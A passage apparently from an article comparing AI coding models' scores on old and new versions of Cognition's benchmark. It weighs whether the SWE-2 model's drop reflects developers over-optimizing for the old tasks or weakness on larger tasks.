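| SWE-2 | 50.0 percent | 23.9 percent | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 percent | 28.6 percent | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 percent | 26.3 percent | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 percent | 24.3 percent | 22.7 |

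The gap between the best and worst of these six models grew from 7.6 to 21.6 points. One explanation is that the old tasks were too easy to reveal differences that already existed. Another is that some developers had optimized their models for tasks like the old ones, and the gains didn't carry over to the new ones.

SWE-2, which fell from third place to last, is apparently a successor to Cognition's own SWE-1.5. A model from the company that made the test is the one most likely to be over-optimized for the old version. But the new tasks are also much larger, and SWE-2 may be worse at large tasks. Cognition could check by writing new tasks as easy as the old ones. If SWE-2 did much worse on these than on the old tasks, while the other models did about equally well on both, over-optimization would be the likelier explanation.
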